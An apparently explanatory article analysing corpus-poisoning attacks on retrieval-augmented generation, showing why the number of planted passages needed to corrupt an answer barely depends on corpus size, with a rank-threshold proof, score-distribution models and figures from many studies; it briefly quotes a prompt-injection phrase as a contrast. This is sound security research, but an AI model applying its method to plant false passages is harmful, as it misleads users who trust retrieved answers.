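# Why the cost of poisoning one retrieved answer barely depends on the size of the corpus

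## How a system that searches before answering can be poisoned

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two steps. A program called the retriever first searches a collection of texts, the corpus, for passages relevant to the question. A language model then uses those passages to write an answer. Developers use RAG because a language model alone has no information newer than its training data and sometimes produces made-up facts. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity AI rely on it, as do many in-house assistants that answer from a company's files.

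The model treats whatever the search returns as evidence, which the system's operator often neither wrote nor checked. So a person who adds a few false passages to the corpus can sometimes decide what the system answers without altering the model. Researchers call this corpus poisoning or knowledge poisoning, and most attack research on such systems focuses on it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by method, and 42 of them start with content that the attacker plants before any search takes place.

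### One question, from search to answer

Suppose a user asks, "In what year did the lighthouse at Marrow Bay open?" (The place is invented.) The corpus contains a few passages that give the right year, 1874, some others about the bay and other lighthouses, and about two million on unrelated subjects.

The system prepares its corpus long before the question arrives. Practical systems split documents into chunks, as *Confundo* (2026) points out, and the retriever can return each chunk as a separate passage. An encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers. The encoder is a neural network trained to give related texts similar vectors. When the question arrives, the same encoder or a companion network turns it into a vector $q$, and the retriever computes how similar $q$ is to each passage's vector $p$.

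Two measures of similarity are common. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count:

$$q \cdot p = q_1p_1 + q_2p_2 + \dots + q_np_n \qquad\qquad \cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

With vectors of just two numbers one can do this by hand. Let the lighthouse question be (3, 4), which has length 5. A passage about the opening of the Marrow Bay light sits at (4, 3), also of length 5. Its dot product with the question is 12 + 12 = 24 and its cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A general history of lighthouses sits at (12, 5), of length 13, with a dot product of 56 and a cosine of 56/65, or about 0.86. A passage on tax law at (4, −3) scores zero on both. Cosine puts the Marrow Bay passage first, while the dot product puts the general history first, because it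 also rewards long vectors. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, judge the dot product the more exposed of the two, since it leaves an attacker more room to raise a score. (Some retrievers use no vectors from a neural network at all and score passages by the words they share with the question. The ranking step that follows is the same.)

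The retriever now sorts the passages by score and keeps the *k* highest, the top-*k*. Often *k* is 5 or 10. Write $S(q,p)$ for the score, $C$ for the corpus and $N$ for the number of passages in it:

$$R_k(q, C) = \text{the } k \text{ passages in } C \text{ with the largest } S(q,p)$$

$$\text{answer} = \text{LLM}\big(q,\; R_k(q, C)\big)$$

The corpus affects the second formula only through $R_k$. If $N$ is 2,681,468 and $k$ is 5, the model receives only five passages and none of the other 2,681,463. Suppose that in the Marrow Bay case, three of the five retrieved passages give the year 1874 and the other two only describe the bay. The model then answers 1874.

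### What the attacker can and cannot do

Now suppose an attacker wants the system to answer 1902. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard description of this attacker, who picks a *target question* and a false *target answer* in advance and adds a few passages to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the rest of the corpus, query the language model or look inside it. In the "white-box" setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a public retriever. In the "black-box" setting, the attacker has neither the retriever's parameters nor a way to query it.

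*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can publish documents but cannot change the user's question, the clean documents, the retriever's parameters or *k*. This attack differs from a jailbreak, which tampers with the user's prompt, and from training-data poisoning, which changes the model itself. It also differs from prompt injection, which hides commands in a retrieved page ("ignore your instructions and..."), because the false passage about Marrow Bay contains only a wrong date and no command.

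Attacks commonly make the strong assumption that the attacker knows the question in advance. All seven targeted attacks that Zhang and colleagues compare make it, and none requires the attacker to see the corpus. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on questions fixed beforehand from attacks on future questions that the attacker can't foresee, and place PoisonedRAG in the first group.

### Two conditions for success

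Zou and colleagues set two conditions for a planted passage to work. The *retrieval condition* is that the retriever ranks the passage among the top-*k* for the target question. The *generation condition* is that the model gives the target answer, here 1902, when the planted passage is the only text it has to read. They reason that a passage that works alone will probably also work alongside others. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, since three clean passages that give the answer as 1874 may well outweigh one that gives it as 1902.

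In experiments, a planted text can meet one condition without meeting the other. Zou and colleagues compared several kinds of planted text on Natural Questions, a set of questions with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia, using five passages per question. Texts that closely matched the question but supported no particular answer filled the top five search results and produced the target answer 3% of the time. Texts optimised to steer the model, but not to be retrieved, never reached the top five and succeeded 2% of the time. The retriever returned about half of the plain false statements, which succeeded 69% of the time.

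In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the attacker only one passage per question. Under every attack they tried, at least one planted passage reached the top five for every Natural Questions target, but the success rate ranged from 0.30 to 0.91 depending on the attack and the model. The perfect retrieval means little because the corpus held only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, but the range of success rates shows that a retrieved passage can still often fail the generation condition.

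Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, removed planted passages to test how many the model needs to read to give the attacker's answer. With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, 90 of 100 answers changed to the attacker's, and 87 of those 90 changed back when the researchers removed the planted text. They then kept one planted passage at a time. In 91 of the 92 cases where the poisoned system had given the attacker's answer, at least one of the passages could produce it by itself.

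These counts come from string matching, which scores an answer as a success even when the model mentions the false claim only to reject it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, string matching counted 60 successes in 100 with one planted passage per question, while a second language model used as a judge counted 35 clear endorsements. So the evidence that one passage is enough is somewhat weaker for getting the model to endorse the false answer than for getting that answer into the output.

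The generation condition is still not hard to meet with newer models, at least in some fields. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with documents that were merely out of date. On its own, the model answered 92 to 100% of the items correctly, depending on the field. Outdated documents misled it on 74 of 83 medical items, but on only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in code and 2 of 15 in policy. The code and policy samples are very small, but the gap between medicine and the other fields is wide.

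The model reads *k* passages whether the corpus holds a thousand or ten million, so a larger corpus can protect the target question only by changing which passages the retriever returns. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), who built a filter against the attack in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also treat a place in the top-*k* as necessary for the attack to work.

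### Counting the poison

The *poison count* is the number of planted passages in a corpus, and the *poison rate* is their share of the whole corpus. If the count stays fixed, the rate falls as the corpus grows. Five passages planted among 2,681,468 clean ones give a rate of 5/2,681,473, or about 0.0002%. The table shows the rate for the same five passages in corpora that researchers use for these experiments. SciFact is a small scientific collection, NFCorpus is a small medical one, and MS MARCO comes from web pages.

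| Corpus | Clean passages | Rate with five planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 3,633 | 0.14% |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.10% |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.00019% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.00010% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.00006% |

From top to bottom the rate falls by a factor of about 2,400 while the count stays at five. (The word "rate" needs some care in this literature. *TrustRAG* (2025) defines the poison rate against the number of passages the system retrieves, so that four planted passages with *k* = 5 make a rate of 80%. By that definition the size of the corpus doesn't enter at all.)

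Sung and colleagues varied the poisoning rate while keeping the number of planted documents per question fixed. They gave each SciFact question five planted documents of its own. In one condition they attacked a single question at a time, for a rate of 0.10%. In the other they attacked all 300 questions at once in a shared corpus, which raised the rate to 22.45%. With a retriever that combines word matching and vectors, every question had at least one of its own planted documents in the top ten under both conditions. The average number of planted documents in a top ten rose from 5.00 to 6.34 in the shared corpus, because some of the extra 1,495 documents appeared in the results of questions they were not meant for. The study measured only retrieval, not the resulting answers.

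Although one passage is often enough, attackers in these studies plant five, mostly to fill the context. With *k* = 5, five planted passages can take every place and leave the model no clean evidence. Zou and colleagues found that success rises with the number of planted passages until it reaches *k*, then levels off. Where the context has more room, extra passages take up a larger share of it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about building rules. The system's answers cited a lone planted passage in all 225 poisoned runs. Planting five did not improve retrieval, but it raised the planted share of the cited references from about 22% to about 42%.

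*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes that raising *k*, the number of passages retrieved, while holding the number of poisoned passages at five brings in competing evidence, which can dilute the false claim. The poison count therefore seems best measured against *k*, which the operator sets and which need not grow with the corpus. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) defines the number of planted passages per question and the retrieval depth as separate parameters, and the attacker controls only the number of planted passages.

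### Which cost stays constant

The number of passages an attacker must plant for each target question barely depends on the size of the corpus. An attacker with a hundred target questions needs roughly a hundred times as many passages as an attacker with one.

Writing each passage takes little effort. Zou and colleagues averaged between 1.2 and 2.7 calls to GPT-4 per passage, depending on the dataset.

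Getting the text into the corpus is probably the harder part, and the experiments mostly don't test it. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a malicious editor could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and mention fake news sites and company insiders as other routes. Lu and colleagues assume the attacker has access and leave open whether any real deployment would allow it. The difficulty depends on who may publish and who checks. A vetted private archive of 3,000 files could easily be harder to plant text in than an open encyclopaedia with millions of pages, so corpora that can be poisoned with the same number of passages are not necessarily equally easy to poison.

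The retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question, so adding a million clean passages on tax law does not stop a planted passage from giving the model the year 1902 for the lighthouse question. Adding them would dilute the poison if the system chose passages at random. With five planted passages in the Natural Questions corpus and five random draws, the model would see a planted one about once in 107,000 questions, and in a corpus ten times the size, about once in a million. With ranked retrieval from the same corpus, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each target question and obtained the false answer for 97% of the questions. Only clean passages that score well on the lighthouse question can displace the planted ones, so the effect of corpus size depends on how many of those are added as the corpus grows.

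## The entry threshold: what a poisoned passage has to beat

Call a passage poisoned if the attacker planted it, and clean otherwise. Take one question and score every passage in the corpus against it. Sort the clean scores from high to low as $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ and the poisoned scores as $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ The retriever returns the *k* highest scores from the two lists together. Assume for now that no two scores are equal and that the corpus holds at least *k* clean passages. Then for any *j* up to *k* (and up to the number of passages planted):

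$$\text{at least } j \text{ poisoned passages reach the top-}k \iff p_j > s_{k-j+1}$$

For *j* = 1, the best poisoned passage must beat $s_k$, the *k*-th highest clean score, which we call the *entry threshold*. For *j* = *k*, the condition becomes $p_k > s_1$, so to take every place the attacker needs *k* poisoned passages that all beat the best clean one.

We can prove this by counting the passages that rank above the *j*-th poisoned passage, of which exactly *j* − 1 are poisoned. If $p_j > s_{k-j+1}$, at most *k* − *j* clean passages rank above it, for a total of at most *k* − 1. The *j*-th poisoned passage therefore reaches the top-*k*, as do the *j* − 1 poisoned passages above it. If instead $p_j < s_{k-j+1}$, at least *k* − *j* + 1 clean passages rank above it. Together with the *j* − 1 poisoned ones, they fill all *k* places, so neither the *j*-th poisoned passage nor any lower-scoring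 one reaches the top-*k*.

### An example with five places

Let *k* be 5 and take the Marrow Bay question again, with invented scores. The five best clean passages score 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88. The top three give the year 1874 and the other two only describe the bay. A general history of lighthouses comes sixth with 0.86. The attacker plants five passages that give the year 1902, and they score 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.89 and 0.87.

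| Poisoned passages wanted in the top five | Weakest poisoned score needed for it | Clean score it must beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.88 | yes |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | yes |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.92 | yes |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.94 | no |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.96 | no |

Three poisoned passages pass the entry threshold. The model receives five passages, with scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. Three give the answer 1902 and two give 1874.

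The passage at 0.89 beats the entry threshold of 0.88 but misses the top five because the attacker's higher-scoring passages push it down. It would have come fifth if planted alone, while the passage at 0.87 would have missed even then. Each row down the table has a lower poisoned score and a higher score to beat, so every row after the first "no" is also a "no".

Retrieval studies measure different parts of this table. *ProGRank* (2026), a paper on a defence that re-orders search results, reports a poison hit rate and a poison recall rate. The hit rate is the share of questions with at least one poisoned passage in the top-*k*, so it covers only the first row. The recall rate is the share of planted passages that reach the top-*k*, here three out of five.

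*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) uses a different threshold, counting an attack as successful when a planted document outranks the lowest-scoring relevant document. On TREC DL 19, a test set with about 95 relevant documents per question, the attack succeeded by that measure in 98.4% of cases but put a planted document in the top ten in only 43.4%. On Natural Questions, which averages 1.2 relevant documents per question, the figures were 41.7% and 49.0%. A 98% success rate by this measure may therefore reveal little about how often a planted document would reach a model that reads ten passages.

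### Why the size of the corpus drops out

The condition does not include *N*, the number of passages in the corpus. The corpus affects the outcome only through its *k* best scores for this question. If an archive of 3,000 passages and a web crawl of three billion have the same top five scores, the same poisoned passages will enter the top five in both.

Adding a million passages on tax law to the example, all scoring below 0.88, would not change the five best clean scores or any row of the table. Adding a single clean passage that scores 0.91 would raise the entry threshold from 0.88 to 0.90, and the poisoned passage at 0.89 would no longer get in, even if it were the only one. The three stronger poisoned passages would still get in. To cut them to two, the new clean passage would have to score above 0.93.

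The condition also limits how many poisoned passages are useful. The retriever returns *k* passages, so the model can never read more than *k* poisoned ones, however many the attacker plants and however large the corpus is. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) shows the number levelling off in a very small collection. One poisoned rule made up 1.6% of the knowledge base, which implies about sixty clean rules, and about 85% of the test prompts retrieved it. The number of poisoned rules in the model's context levelled off at an average of 2.65 when poison made up about 7.7% of the base, or roughly five rules. The number can level off below *k* because any clean passage that outscores the poison keeps its place.

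The condition also determines which clean passages lose their places. When *j* poisoned passages enter the top *k*, the *k* − *j* highest-ranked clean passages stay and the lowest-ranked ones drop out. Sung and colleagues' SciFact tests with combined word and vector matching fit this pattern. Before any attack, the top ten held at least one relevant clean document for 66.3% of the questions. One planted document reached the top ten for every question and lowered that share to 64.7%. Five planted documents took half the places and lowered it to 54.7%.

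### Why a passage written for the question scores high

Most clean passages on a subject weren't written to answer this one question. Suppose a passage in a lighthouse keeper's memoir gives the opening year of the Marrow Bay light in one sentence and spends the rest on storms. The passage's single vector then mostly reflects storms. A poisoned passage can be only about the opening year. The retriever's score measures relevance, not truth, so a false passage written to address the question can still score well.

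Zou and colleagues planted five poisoned passages per question and retrieved five passages. On average, poisoned passages filled 96% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions, 89% on MS MARCO and 100% (after rounding) on HotpotQA. When they fill all five places, even the weakest of them has outscored the best clean passage. This happened for nearly every target question on HotpotQA, which has more than five million clean passages.

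Some of that advantage comes from wording, because the poisoned passages in this experiment repeat the target question. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted the repeated question from the released passages and found that the retriever still returned 93% of them. When Zou and colleagues tested their passages without the question, the retriever returned 99% on HotpotQA but only 48% on Natural Questions and 36% on MS MARCO. The two studies disagree sharply on Natural Questions. A different retriever, corpus or number of results could explain the gap, but the 93% figure clearly doesn't hold everywhere. Being on topic seems to be enough to get a passage retrieved for some questions, while others also require the closer match in wording.

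### Where the premises can fail

The rank condition holds for any set of distinct scores, provided the retriever returns the *k* highest. For a million irrelevant passages to change nothing, each passage's score must also stay the same when other passages are added. With vectors from a fixed encoder it does, because the score depends only on the question and the passage.

Word matching is more complicated because a passage's score depends on the rest of the corpus. The standard method, BM25, gives more weight to words that are rare in the corpus and adjusts for a passage's length relative to the average. Adding a million passages on tax law makes "lighthouse" rarer and raises its weight. Clean and poisoned passages that contain the word both score higher, but the weights of different words change by different amounts, so two passages can swap ranks. Sung and colleagues avoided this by computing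 the word statistics on the clean corpus and freezing them, which isolates the effect of the added documents. A live system that updates its statistics would behave somewhat differently.

Their combined retriever departs from the premise in another way. It scores a document by its ranks in two lists, adding $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ for each list. A clean document that ranks first in both scores 2/61, or 0.0328. If five planted documents rank above it in both lists, its score drops to 2/66, or 0.0303, although its text hasn't changed. One can still apply the rank condition, but only by comparing clean and poisoned scores that were both computed after the documents were planted.

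When the researchers in the same study attacked one NFCorpus question at a time, 87.6% of the questions had one of their own planted documents in the BM25 top ten. When they attacked all the questions together in a shared corpus, the share rose to 97.2%. If scores were fixed, the share couldn't rise, because documents planted for other questions could only push a question's own planted documents out of the top ten. Refitting the word statistics on the poisoned corpus would explain the rise, as might a different order among tied documents.

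The argument assumes an exact search, which scores the question against every passage. Large systems often use an approximate index, which examines only the likeliest part of the corpus and sometimes misses a passage that belongs in the top-*k*. Missing a clean passage lowers the effective threshold, while missing the poisoned one makes the attack fail whatever that passage's score. The entry condition then applies to the passages that the search examines. Systems that search in stages set a threshold at each stage. In Sung and colleagues' tests, the combined retriever first takes the top 100 from each list, so a document has to be in the top 100 of at least one list before it can compete for the final ten.

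When a poisoned passage and a clean one tie for the last place, the way the software orders ties decides which one is retrieved. Exact copies always tie, so if *c* clean passages score above a poisoned text, where *c* is less than *k*, copies of that text can fill the remaining *k* − *c* places. An operator can prevent this by deleting duplicates, but the attacker can plant five different texts instead. When Zou and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their poisoned corpora, the success rates did not change, because the passages for each question already differed. Copies of a clean passage can also help the defence. If five websites carry the same good history of the Marrow Bay light, and it scores 0.96, the entry threshold is 0.96.

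*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* points out that attackers cannot predict *k*, the number of passages retrieved. A larger *k* makes entry easier because the threshold moves further down the list of clean scores. In the example, going from five places to six lowers it from 0.88 to 0.86. But a larger *k* also leaves more room for clean text. With five poisoned passages per question, Zou and colleagues got the false answer for 99% of the HotpotQA questions at *k* = 5 and 41% at *k* = 50. Raising *k* therefore weakened the attack but did not stop it, and the model had to read ten times as many passages.

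**A known wording.** Both lists of scores belong to one exact question. If the user phrases it differently, the retriever scores everything again, and the poisoned passages may lose more than the clean ones. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each target question in five ways and ran the attack with the old poisoned passages:

| Question set | Poisoned share of the top five, original wording | Poisoned share, reworded | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, reworded |
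|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96% | 83% | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 89% | 70% | 91% | 79% |

So knowing what the user will ask matters more to the attacker than knowing the exact words. Sung and colleagues tested how much of the wording the attacker needs, using 162 long SciFact questions. Planted documents containing two random content words from the question, about a fifth of its content words, reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions. With four words, the share was 89.5%. The attacker in these tests was still targeting a particular question, which is far easier than not knowing the question at all.

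The last two premises hold less well for software that writes its own searches. Zou and colleagues tested an agent, a language model that works in steps and decides at each step what to look up. The attack succeeded on 72% of targets from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO, well below the rates for a single search. The agent may search several times in its own words, so the attacker faces several thresholds, none of them for the exact question in the test set.

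### Getting in and being believed

The condition defines the score a poisoned passage needs, but a given passage may not reach it. On NFCorpus, some attacks failed even though the attacker knew the full question. With the combined retriever, a single planted document missed the top ten for 11% of the questions, and planting five lowered that only to 9%. These questions are very short, with a median of two content words, so a clean medical document can probably match them about as well as a planted one. With a small neural encoder, however, five planted documents failed for only about 1% of the questions.

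A poisoned passage that reaches the top-*k* must also meet the generation condition to produce the false answer. To test this, Zou and colleagues fixed how many of the five passages the model read were poisoned, choosing the poisoned ones at random. On Natural Questions, one poisoned passage produced the false answer 48% of the time, two 76%, three 84%, four 90% and five 100%. So in this test, beating only the entry threshold gave the attacker the false answer on about half the questions, and the attacker had to beat the higher clean scores to get the rest.

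Zou and colleagues' 48% and Dahal and Xiong's finding that one passage was enough in 91 of 92 cases can both be right. Dahal and Xiong counted a case if any of the five planted passages worked by itself, whereas Zou and colleagues picked one at random. An attacker who plants a single passage without testing it would get a result closer to the 48%.

Zou and colleagues describe cases in which poisoned passages were retrieved but failed to produce the attacker's answer. When the question was who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?", a poisoned passage named John Newton, but the retriever also returned a clean passage naming William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered Dix. In another case, all the retrieved passages were poisoned, but GPT-3.5 still gave the right name for a chemical ion because the false text mentioned it in passing.

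## How fast the threshold rises as passages are added

As long as every passage keeps its score, adding a clean passage can raise the entry threshold or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. The threshold therefore rises with *N*, at a rate that depends on how the new passages score on the target question.

### Most new passages change nothing

Start with an assumption that favours the defender: every clean passage is as likely as any other to match the question. Each clean score is then an independent draw from one distribution, with no ties. Now add one passage to a corpus of *N*. All *N* + 1 passages have the same chance of holding any given rank, so the new one enters the clean top-*k* with probability *k*/(*N* + 1), whatever the distribution looks like. As the corpus grows from *N* to *M* passages, the expected number of entries is

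$$\sum_{i=N+1}^{M} \frac{k}{i} \;\approx\; k \ln\frac{M}{N}$$

When a corpus grows tenfold, on average *k* ln 10 of the added passages enter the top *k* when they arrive, or about 11.5 when *k* is 5. If a corpus grows from 100,000 passages to a million, about 11.5 of the 900,000 additions enter the top five, and the rest do not change the threshold. For another 11.5 to enter, the corpus has to grow by a further nine million passages.

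After the corpus grows tenfold, 4.5 of the top five passages are new on average. A poisoned passage that matched the question no better than a random clean one would have a chance of about *k*/*N* of entering the top five, and that chance would fall tenfold with every tenfold growth. The attacker avoids this by writing the passage for the question. Whether the passage gets in then depends on how far the threshold has moved, which depends on the distribution's upper tail.

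### If scores follow a normal curve

If the clean scores are normally distributed, the threshold is near the score that a fraction *k*/*N* of clean passages exceed. The table gives its position for *k* = 5. The last column converts it to a cosine similarity, using invented values for the mean (0.30) and standard deviation (0.08).

| Clean passages | Share above the threshold | Standard deviations above the mean | Illustrative similarity |
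|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 1 in 20,000 | 3.89 | 0.61 |
| 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 4.42 | 0.65 |
| 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 4.89 | 0.69 |
| 100 million | 1 in 20 million | 5.33 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 200 million | 5.73 | 0.76 |

(The positive mean is realistic. Random directions would have an average cosine of zero, but *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains that trained encoders crowd texts into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get a large positive cosine. Its level depends on the encoder.)

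Each tenfold increase in corpus size raises the threshold by roughly 2.3/*z* standard deviations, where *z* is the threshold's current height in standard deviations. The steps therefore shrink as the corpus grows, from 0.53 for the first to 0.40 for the last. The threshold also varies by chance from one corpus to another, by about 0.1 standard deviations at a million passages.

A poisoned passage with a similarity score of 0.80 is above the threshold in every row. The threshold would reach 0.70 at about 17 million passages, but it would not reach 0.80 until the corpus held about 24 billion. So in this model, raising a poisoned passage's score from 0.70 to 0.80 offsets a 1,400-fold increase in the size of the corpus.

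To take all five places, an attacker must beat the best clean score instead of the fifth-best, which isn't much harder. In a corpus of a million passages, the best clean score is 0.68 and the fifth-best is 0.65. The best score is about what the fifth-best would be in a corpus five times the size.

### Thicker and thinner tails

If the upper tail is exponential, the threshold grows in proportion to ln *N*, so each tenfold increase in *N* adds the same amount, 2.3 times the scale of the tail. A heavy tail, in which the share of scores above *t* falls like $t^{-\alpha}$, is worse for the attacker because the threshold grows like $N^{1/\alpha}$. With α = 4, each tenfold increase in *N* multiplies the threshold by 1.78.

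Cosine similarity cannot keep growing in either of these ways, because it cannot exceed 1. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives its exact distribution for random directions in *m* dimensions, which has mean zero and variance 1/*m*. With 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036. The fifth-best of 100,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14 with the question, and the fifth-best of a billion only about 0.2. Real texts score far higher, so this model greatly underestimates the threshold an attacker's passage must beat.

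Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample, sorts tails into three families. Normal and exponential tails belong to the Gumbel family, heavy tails to the Fréchet family, and tails with a hard upper limit, such as those of cosine similarity scores, to the Weibull family. In *Surprise*, Bahri, Zheng and colleagues (2020) applied the theory to search results, fitting a curve to each query's top scores to decide where to cut off the list. They forced the fitted tail to be unbounded, so their fits cannot show which family real scores belong to. They also note that the distance that counts as relevant varies from query to query and shifts as documents are added.

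### How well the normal model fits

Researchers have argued about how retrieval scores are distributed since the 1960s. *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2019) lists models that pair two normal curves, two exponentials, two gammas, or a normal curve for relevant documents with an exponential for the rest. According to *On the Estimation and Use of Statistical Modelling in Information Retrieval* (2019), normal, exponential, Poisson and gamma curves can all model the scores of non-relevant documents. It also reports that an early test on one search engine found no evidence that its scores were normally distributed. Much of this work is about word-matching systems.

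Some evidence suggests that cosines between vectors from neural networks roughly follow a normal curve, at least near the middle. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) plots the cosines between pairs of input vectors for the tokens (words and word fragments) of many language models. The average cosine is positive for most of the models, and once the curves are rescaled to the same mean and spread, they resemble each other and a normal curve. However, this evidence comes from pairs of tokens, not from questions paired with passages.

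*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) compares the normal curve with a histogram of 10,000 pairs of vectors. A sample of that size provides almost no information about the threshold. With a million passages and *k* = 5, the threshold depends on the top 1 in 200,000 scores, and 10,000 pairs would contain an average of only 0.05 scores that high.

The mean and spread also differ between questions. *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (2023) notes that score distributions vary across questions even within a single model, so no one cutoff fits them all. The table is therefore a guide to how slowly a threshold can rise, but it does not predict the threshold for a particular question.

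### A flat count and a falling chance

An attacker needs only one poisoned passage to get into the top-*k*, whatever the size of the corpus, if that passage is good enough to clear the threshold. But the chance that a passage of a given quality clears the threshold falls as the corpus grows.

Suppose an attacker writes one passage for each of many target questions, and the passages' scores are normally distributed around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.07 (again invented). Of these passages, 99.6% clear the threshold in the table when the corpus holds 100,000 passages, 98% at a million, 94% at ten million, 85% at a hundred million and 72% at a billion. As the corpus grows 10,000-fold, the attacker loses about a quarter of the targets, but one passage is still enough for each of the others.

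Adding near-identical copies of a passage doesn't help if the original misses the threshold. If a passage scores 0.70 and the threshold is 0.73, a hundred copies also score about 0.70 and miss. Extra passages help only if their scores differ enough for one to land above the threshold, which rarely happened in Sung and colleagues' NFCorpus test. All five documents planted for a question missed for 1 question in 11. If they had missed independently, this would have happened for about 1 question in 62,000, so whatever made the first document fail evidently made most of the others fail too. For these questions, the attacker needs a passage that scores higher and may not be able to write one.

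### False positives in a growing index

Reimers and Gurevych (2020) asked how often an irrelevant passage outranks the relevant one, which they call a false positive. Their paper, *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, is the best-known study of how corpus growth affects retrieval. It involves no attacker, but the relevant passage has a fixed score, so how often it is outranked shows how growth affects the second quantity, the chance that a passage of fixed quality is retrieved.

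Their theorem states that false positives become more likely as the index grows and as the vectors get shorter. Take an index of *n* passages with one relevant passage, at an angle θ from the question. If each irrelevant passage independently has probability *p* of lying closer to the question, then

$$P(\text{false positive}) = 1-(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The first half of the theorem follows at once, because this rises with *n*. For the second half, they assume that the irrelevant vectors are spread evenly over a sphere in *d* dimensions. Then *p* is the share of the sphere's surface that lies closer to the question than the relevant passage does:

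$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{\sin^2\theta}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2},\, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function, which statistical software can compute. For a relevant passage with a cosine of 0.5, *p* is about 8 in 10 billion when *d* is 128, so a billion random vectors would include at least one false positive a little more than half the time. When *d* is 768, *p* is below $10^{-49}$, and no real corpus could be large enough to make a false positive likely.

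Reimers and Gurevych say this is only a lower bound, since real encoders use a small part of the sphere. To measure the effect, they began with 7,433 relevant passages for 6,980 questions from MS MARCO and added random passages from the same collection until the index held all 8.8 million. They scored each question as 1 divided by the rank of the relevant passage, or zero if it fell outside the top ten. With 768 dimensions and their better training method, the average score was 0.91 for an index of 10,000 passages and 0.29 for the full index. With 128 dimensions, it fell from 0.90 to 0.27, so index size mattered far more than dimension over this range. BM25, the word-matching method, dropped from 0.80 to 0.18.

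Part of that fall is an artefact of the labelling. Most MS MARCO questions have only one passage labelled as relevant, although other passages would answer them just as well, and every such passage that the researchers added counted as an error. So they ran a second experiment in which they added random strings of lowercase letters and spaces, which could not be relevant, and counted the questions for which at least one string outranked the relevant passage. DPR, the retriever in the last two rows, takes a title as input along with each passage.

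| Retriever | 100 thousand strings | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural, 128 dimensions | 2.87% | 4.20% | 6.00% | 8.11% |
| Neural, 768 dimensions | 2.12% | 3.32% | 5.09% | 7.03% |
| DPR, random string as title | 0.17% | 0.28% | 0.34% | 0.51% |
| DPR, real Wikipedia title | 2.48% | 5.59% | 9.31% | 12.08% |

These rates are far above what the formula gives, as Reimers and Gurevych note, but they rise slowly. If every question had the same *p*, a thousandfold increase in the number of strings would have raised the 768-dimension rate from 2% to nearly 100%, but it only reached 7%. Most likely, a minority of questions are vulnerable to random strings and the rest are hardly affected. In the DPR rows, putting a real title on a passage of gibberish raised the rate about 24-fold at 100 million strings, which suggests how such a passage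 can outrank a real one.

Later research on dimension has mostly not examined corpus size. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that the number of dimensions limits which sets of top-*k* results a retriever can return for any question. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained two families of models with many vector lengths. Longer vectors kept improving results on tasks close to the training task, with diminishing returns, but worsened results on some other tasks. The experiments varied dimension and model size but not corpus size, so they don't show whether longer vectors would slow the decline.

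### Measurements with newer models

*CoRECT* (Caspari, Dinzinger and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest recent test of corpus size. It used 65 questions with exactly ten relevant passages each, added 100 hard distractors per question and filled the rest of the corpus with random passages. The table shows the share of relevant passages that reached the top 100.

| Encoder | 10 thousand passages | 1 million | 100 million |
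|---|---|---|---|
| Jina V3 | 84% | 71% | 44% |
| Multilingual E5 | 84% | 75% | 51% |
| Snowflake V2 | 82% | 75% | 53% |
| Snowflake V1 | 80% | 72% | 51% |

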